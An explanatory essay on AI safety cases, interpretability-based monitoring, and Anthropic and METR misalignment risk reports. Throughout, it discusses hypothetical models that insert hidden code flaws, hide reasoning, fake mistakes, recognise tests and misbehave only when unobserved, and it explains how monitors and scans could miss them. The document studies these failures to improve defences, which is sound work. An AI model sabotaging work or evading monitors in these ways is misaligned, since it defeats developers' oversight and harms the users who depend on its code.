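How much each virtue should count depends on what someone wants to conclude from the explanation. Anyone who writes a safety case has to state that conclusion. Engineers in safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades, but many of the ones for advanced AI are still sketches. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a sketch as the outline of an argument a developer could make that a given system is safe in a given context. The details are hypothetical, and the sketch is meant to show how the evidence would fit together and which crucial pieces are missing. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) hopes that such sketches can become building blocks for full safety cases.

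### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom, and arguments in between that say why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a company wants a model to write code for its servers. Its main claim is that over the next year the model won't put a hidden flaw into the code without someone catching it in time. Nobody can test that directly, so the company splits it into smaller claims:

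1. Whenever the model plans to insert a flaw, a particular feature inside it is active.
2. A monitor notices when that feature is active.
3. Engineers stop the code before it runs.

Interpretability research would provide the evidence for the first claim, tests of the monitor for the second, and drills for the third. The argument is that if all three claims are true, someone will catch every planned flaw. If the company is 90% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, it can be only about 73% sure that all three are true.

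Writing the argument out also exposes gaps that better evidence wouldn't close. The main claim covers every hidden flaw, but the three smaller claims cover only the flaws the model plans. For example, a perfect monitor for bad intentions would miss a flaw the model introduced by mistakenly copying an insecure example.

### The interpretability sketch

Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a 2024 post for Anthropic, includes a sketch based on interpretability. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that might, for example, help people carry out catastrophic attacks, replicate themselves in the real world or do AI research on their own. The sketch addresses the risk that such a model deliberately undermines the tests and monitors meant to catch it. Grosse presents it as a hypothetical example, not company policy.

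Its central claim is that the model can't sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without activating features that Anthropic is watching, which would lead to a detailed analysis of the session. The procedure has roughly six steps:

1. Break the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool.
2. Pick out "features of high concern", such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan. Candidates include features that become active when someone instructs the model to misbehave or alters its activations to make it do so.
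3. Check these features in model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. If suppressing a feature stops the bad behaviour, count the feature as a cause of it.
4. Monitor the features while people use the model. If those of high concern are active more than a handful of times, withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.
5. Turn features up and down to see whether the model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested.
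6. Play red-blue games, in which a red team builds a misaligned model organism and a blue team tries to detect it with the same tools.

The first step depends on the explanation being faithful to the model. If the autoencoder fails to reconstruct the part of the activation that carries the harmful plan, none of its features will show the plan, even if its average reconstruction score is good.

The second and fourth steps assume understanding. Researchers name a feature "intent to carry out a harmful plan" based on the inputs they have, so applying that name to inputs nobody has tried is a prediction. The third step assumes mechanistic faithfulness, and that a model that became misaligned by accident would work the same way as one that researchers misaligned on purpose. The fifth step needs a feature that changes the model's belief about being tested without changing much else.

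The red-blue games test the whole procedure at once, so their result doesn't depend on anyone's account of why the procedure works. But they show only that it works on the kinds of model the red team thought to build.

Grosse also warns developers not to use these features as a training signal, because that could teach the model to misbehave without activating them. His sketch is based on the assumption that a model couldn't learn to hide its activations without such a signal, but he acknowledges that a real safety case would have to justify this. One commenter suggested a test on existing models, in which researchers would ask Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, then check whether larger models are better at it.

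### Features that almost never fire

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find the features of high concern. These features have to be almost completely inactive in normal use, because otherwise the fourth step would force Anthropic to withdraw every model. But an autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data. If a feature is active in one out of every ten billion activations and the autoencoder trains on one billion, there is about a 90% chance that its training data contains no examples of the feature. Even if the data contained a few, learning the feature would barely lower the autoencoder's average error, so the autoencoder would be unlikely to learn it.

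Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways around this:

- Researchers could learn the features from an earlier version of the model that hasn't had safety training, and hope that they carry over to the final version.
- They could run the model on transcripts of harmful behaviour that it didn't write itself.
- They could instruct it to behave badly, though a developer wants a model that refuses to do catastrophic things even when someone tells it to.
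- They could push its activations towards bad behaviour, but it isn't clear how to use the resulting features on the unaltered model.

Features of medium concern are easier to find, because they also occur in harmless contexts. A model may lie while role-playing a dishonest car salesman or playing a party game. If researchers find a "deception" feature in such a context, it might also be active when the model assures an engineer that code with a hidden flaw is safe.

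All these approaches depend on a feature meaning the same thing where researchers found it and where it matters. Goldowsky-Dill thought that researchers could gather enough evidence to show this is likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. They would need several realistic model organisms. Building a model trained on poisoned data seems feasible, but building a realistic schemer, a model that hides its own goals, seems much harder. Researchers could instead wait and study the first real schemer they catch, though he called this risky.

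One of the post's writers agreed that finding these features was an open problem and might not be possible. If no single feature is a good enough sign of harmful intent, a combination might be. For example, the monitor could raise an alarm when a feature for a harmful plan is active but the features for attributing the thought to a fictional character are not. This might reduce false alarms, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding examples to learn from. The same argument could use circuits instead of features.

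False alarms are also much easier for researchers to measure than missed cases. If people hold 100 million conversations with a model, and one in a million harmless conversations activates the feature, there will be 100 false alarms. To keep them to five, the rate has to be one in 20 million. A developer can measure that because it has plenty of harmless conversations. To measure missed cases, it has only its model organisms. If the feature catches all 20 of them, it could still be missing 14% of cases, since a monitor with that miss rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time. Even this assumes that the real case resembles a random pick from the 20.

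Another commenter objected to the sketch's inference from causes to necessary conditions. If suppressing a feature stops sabotage in a model organism, the feature matters in that model, but another model could carry out sabotage through a different combination of features, or through something that isn't a feature at all. More capable models would presumably have more ways to do it.

Someone else replied that they would be at least 80% confident in a feature catching any particular attempt in deployment if that feature were necessary for every defection in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and if researchers had found it without much tuning on those cases. That would cut the risk by a factor of more than five, provided that the developer responds by shutting the model down. This is a large improvement, but far from the near-certainty that the sketch's central claim suggests.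 The same person doubted that anyone would find such a feature, and worried about false alarms and about model organisms that coordinate to mislead the researchers.

### Why average scores say little about rare failures

Suppose a model inserts a hidden flaw on one input in a million and otherwise behaves well. On a score from 0 to 1, the bad behaviour can shift the average by at most 0.000001. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 10,000 inputs is uncertain by about 0.002, or 2,000 times that shift. An explanation that misses the behaviour can still match the model on 99.9999% of inputs.

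The test probably won't contain the behaviour in the first place. The chance that at least one of 10,000 random inputs triggers it is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00995$$

or about 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it once, a tester needs about 3 million inputs. Meanwhile, 100 million uses of the model would be expected to trigger it 100 times.

The same calculation limits what a test with no failures can prove. If none of 10,000 random inputs triggers a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Over 100 million uses, that allows about 30,000 failures. Such a bound may be good enough where each mistake does little harm and someone can correct it. The sketch based on debate, for example, aims for an upper bound on the proportion of a model's outputs that are misaligned. Even a low bound isn't enough where one output could do irreversible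 harm.

These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. A model that can recognise a test may misbehave only when it is not being tested, and then no number of test inputs would reveal the problem.

Testers are more likely to find a rare behaviour if they know which kinds of input to try, and an explanation can help them choose. If they find a kind of input on which the behaviour occurs once in 100 times, testing 300 of those inputs gives a 95% chance of seeing it. For example, researchers who found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text had a reason to try sticking labels on objects, which a random sample of photographs would hardly ever include. An explanation used this way doesn't have to be complete or even entirely right, since the tests will show whether it was a good lead.

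### The worst mechanism that fits

The company's coding model could be described in two ways. In the first description, the model writes whatever code the user asks for. In the second, it does the same but adds a hidden flaw when the code handles payments on a live server. If no test involves such code, both descriptions fit every output. They may also fit the result of every ablation, since the parts of the model responsible for the flaw would play no role in any of the tests.

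The first description is simpler, and someone who wants to understand the model's ordinary behaviour should prefer it. But a safety reviewer has to ask what happens if the second one is true. If S is the set of mechanisms that fit all the evidence, and r(m) is how often mechanism m would cause harm, then the evidence by itself supports only this guarantee:

$$\text{harm rate} \le \max_{m \in S} r(m)$$

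The preferred explanation is only one member of S, so even if its harm rate is zero, the maximum harm rate across S may be higher. Several explanations often fit the same network, so finding a harmless one is no reason to stop looking for others.

Taken literally, this standard is impossible to meet for a large model, because someone can always imagine a harmful mechanism that no test has triggered. Gross and colleagues did apply it literally in their proofs, and their bounds became loose even for tiny networks. A workable safety case therefore has to include reasons for leaving some mechanisms out of S. For instance, the model may be unable to carry out a harmful plan, or its training may never have rewarded one. Such reasons mostly come from outside the explanation, so an explanation can rarely support a safety claim by itself.

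A reviewer can also weigh the mechanisms by how likely they are. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a harmful exception that occurs once in a million inputs. After 10,000 clean random tests, the chance falls only to 0.99%. If a scan of the model's internals would detect 90% of such exceptions and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the chance to about 0.1%. The best reason to use interpretability in a safety case is that a scan might detect a mechanism without the input that triggers it. But the benefit depends on the 90% detection rate, which someone has to establish for mechanisms that training might actually produce.

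### What each claim needs

An interpretability paper and a safety case can use similar words for very different claims. The four claims below often appear close together in discussions of a single circuit.

| Claim | Measures that support it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| This part matters here | Ablating the part, with more than one kind of replacement and a comparison with random parts | What the part does, and whether it matters on other inputs |
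| Nothing else matters here | Ablating everything outside the explanation; causal scrubbing; running the model on what a reconstruction leaves out; for small networks, a proof | Backup parts, errors that cancel out, and exceptions too rare to affect the average |
| The model will behave alike elsewhere | Correct predictions under new conditions, especially where rival explanations disagree | Conditions that nobody thought of, and changes caused by later training |
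| No harmful mechanism exists | For a small network, a proof that covers every input; for a large one, only partial support from red-blue games, targeted searches and limits on the model's abilities | Mechanisms unlike those that people planted or searched for, and models that recognise tests |

A single experiment can establish the first claim, which is only that something exists. The last claim is that something doesn't exist anywhere in the model, so no number of successful explanations can establish it. For example, a reviewer may understand how a model adds numbers, continues repeated names and writes rhymes, but still have no evidence about what it does with a live payment server.

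If researchers find a harmful mechanism in a model and confirm it with an intervention, they have refuted the claim that the model has none, even if they understand almost nothing else about the model. Interpretability can therefore provide strong grounds for withdrawing a model well before it can do so for releasing one.

### What developers have used in practice

The first report of this kind that Anthropic published made almost no use of interpretability. Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It relied on three claims:

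1. The model is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The evidence was mostly behavioural. In one test, Opus 4 had to do an ordinary task while secretly completing a harmful one. When it could write out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. For the third claim, Anthropic used well over a dozen behavioural tests and hundreds of hours of conversations between staff and the model. Anthropic had already tried the same methods on two model organisms and found the planted problem in both.

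Anthropic wrote that it hadn't used mechanistic interpretability, or other tools based on the model's internals, "in any significant way". It hoped to use them later, because it expected them to give firmer assurance that a model wasn't deliberately undermining its evaluations. Anthropic thought it implausible that Opus 4 was secretly reliable and faking its mistakes, because the model fitted a gradual trend across earlier models. Without that trend, Anthropic would have wanted to rely somewhat more on evidence from inside the model.

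Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance, whereas they were describing the risk as they found it. Anthropic's policy didn't yet require such a document for Opus 4, and they wrote it as practice for models that would need one.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) is the lead author's account of a report that took six months of work and information from hundreds of people. Earlier thinking had treated capability, alignment and control as three separate kinds of evidence, each of which might support a safety case by itself. That approach didn't suit current models, which can already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them. The report instead combined all three kinds for each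 of nine pathways to catastrophe. For instance, the model's limited abilities offer less reassurance about a leak of company secrets than about a long secret operation, which takes more skill.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a separate team within Anthropic reviewed the report. Both agreed with its estimate of the risk but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. METR (2026) later reviewed a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6.

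Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a much more elaborate argument. It covers newer models, including Claude Mythos 5, and divides the case about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report supports the third claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how Anthropic trained these models, and the results of its alignment assessment.

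The eight main claims do not include the claim that researchers understand how the models work. Evidence from a model's internals would be most relevant to the alignment assessment, where it is one input among several. For example, the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 cast doubt on one reassuring test result but did not explain the model's behaviour as a whole.

The August report also lists ways in which it could be wrong. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, recognise tests more often, or change suddenly as they get larger. They might also have forms of misalignment that appear only in certain contexts and are harder to find than Anthropic expects. The live payment server case is an example of this last possibility. Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from very low to low, although it thought the evidence might still support a rating of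 very low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's view of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

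The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

An agreement that rests on models' limited capabilities will not last if the models keep improving. As their abilities increase, the agreement will have to depend more on evidence about the models' goals and about monitoring. METR found this evidence inadequate. Interpretability could strengthen it, so the dispute over how reliable interpretability can become is urgent.

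### Can interpretability rule out deception?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is optimistic about using interpretability to test models for safety. The long-run aim is a "brain scan" that is very likely to detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use MRI scans before and after treatment, and Amodei thinks it will probably be a key part of testing models at ASL-4. He would "bet strongly" on achieving this within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

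His argument starts from the weakness of behavioural tests. If a model is deceptive, testers shouldn't trust its behaviour, and asking it about its goals is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also cites a red-blue exercise in which several blue teams found the planted problem, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. Progress had also been fast. By 2025, researchers could identify millions of concepts in a network and trace the steps between them, neither of which they could do a year earlier.

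Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, researchers had found at most about 3% of them. That is enough to study how models represent bridges or rhymes, but not to show that a model has no feature for a harmful plan, because such a feature could be among those not yet found.

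Nanda took the opposite side in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a post written in a personal capacity. He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one, but had changed his mind. He expected that current research, with or without interpretability, would not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. Interpretability tools make errors and leave parts of a model unexplained, so failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. Methods based only on behaviour can also fail, because a capable model may detect that it is being tested. He still supported investing in interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

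The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Amodei says that this isn't all or nothing, and that each advance makes people better at finding problems. His goal of detecting "most" problems is compatible with Nanda's view that nobody will be able to rule out deception. They disagree about how good the tools can get, and the evidence so far favours Nanda for current models. With 2027 only weeks away, Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't consider its activation-reading monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Amodei's longer-term bet runs until at least 2030, so it is too early to judge.

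### One line of evidence among several

An unreliable method can still be valuable if it fails on different cases from the other methods. Suppose one monitor reads what the model writes, another reads its activations, and each misses 10% of sabotage attempts. If their failures are independent, the pair misses only 1%. If they miss exactly the same attempts, the pair still misses 10%. If the second misses half of the attempts that the first misses, the pair misses 5%.

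There is some reason to expect the two monitors to fail on different attempts, because a model can leave a plan out of its written reasoning while the plan still affects its activations. But the failures won't be fully independent, because a plan spread over many harmless-looking steps, or one that closely resembles ordinary work, might escape both monitors. A safety case that multiplies their failure rates should therefore include tests of both monitors on the same attempts.

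The Opus 4 report shows how one mistake can weaken several lines of evidence that seem separate. All three of its tests of sabotage skills, and much of its evidence about the model's goals, involved monitoring the model's reasoning in some form. After questions from METR, Anthropic found that training had applied some pressure that probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, a fact that internal miscommunication had obscured. Anthropic still thought that deception was very unlikely to have distorted its conclusions, and it moved away from this kind of training for later models.

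The same problem can affect activations, which is why Grosse's sketch forbids training on the monitored features. A developer can also weaken the evidence without training on those features, by discarding each model that the scan flags and training another until one passes. Suppose a scan misses 10% of harmful models and never flags a harmless one. If 1% of training runs produce a harmful model, only about 0.1% of the models that pass the scan will be harmful. If half of all runs do, about 9% will be. A clean scan looks the same in both cases, so a developer who submits one as evidence should also report how many earlier versions failed.
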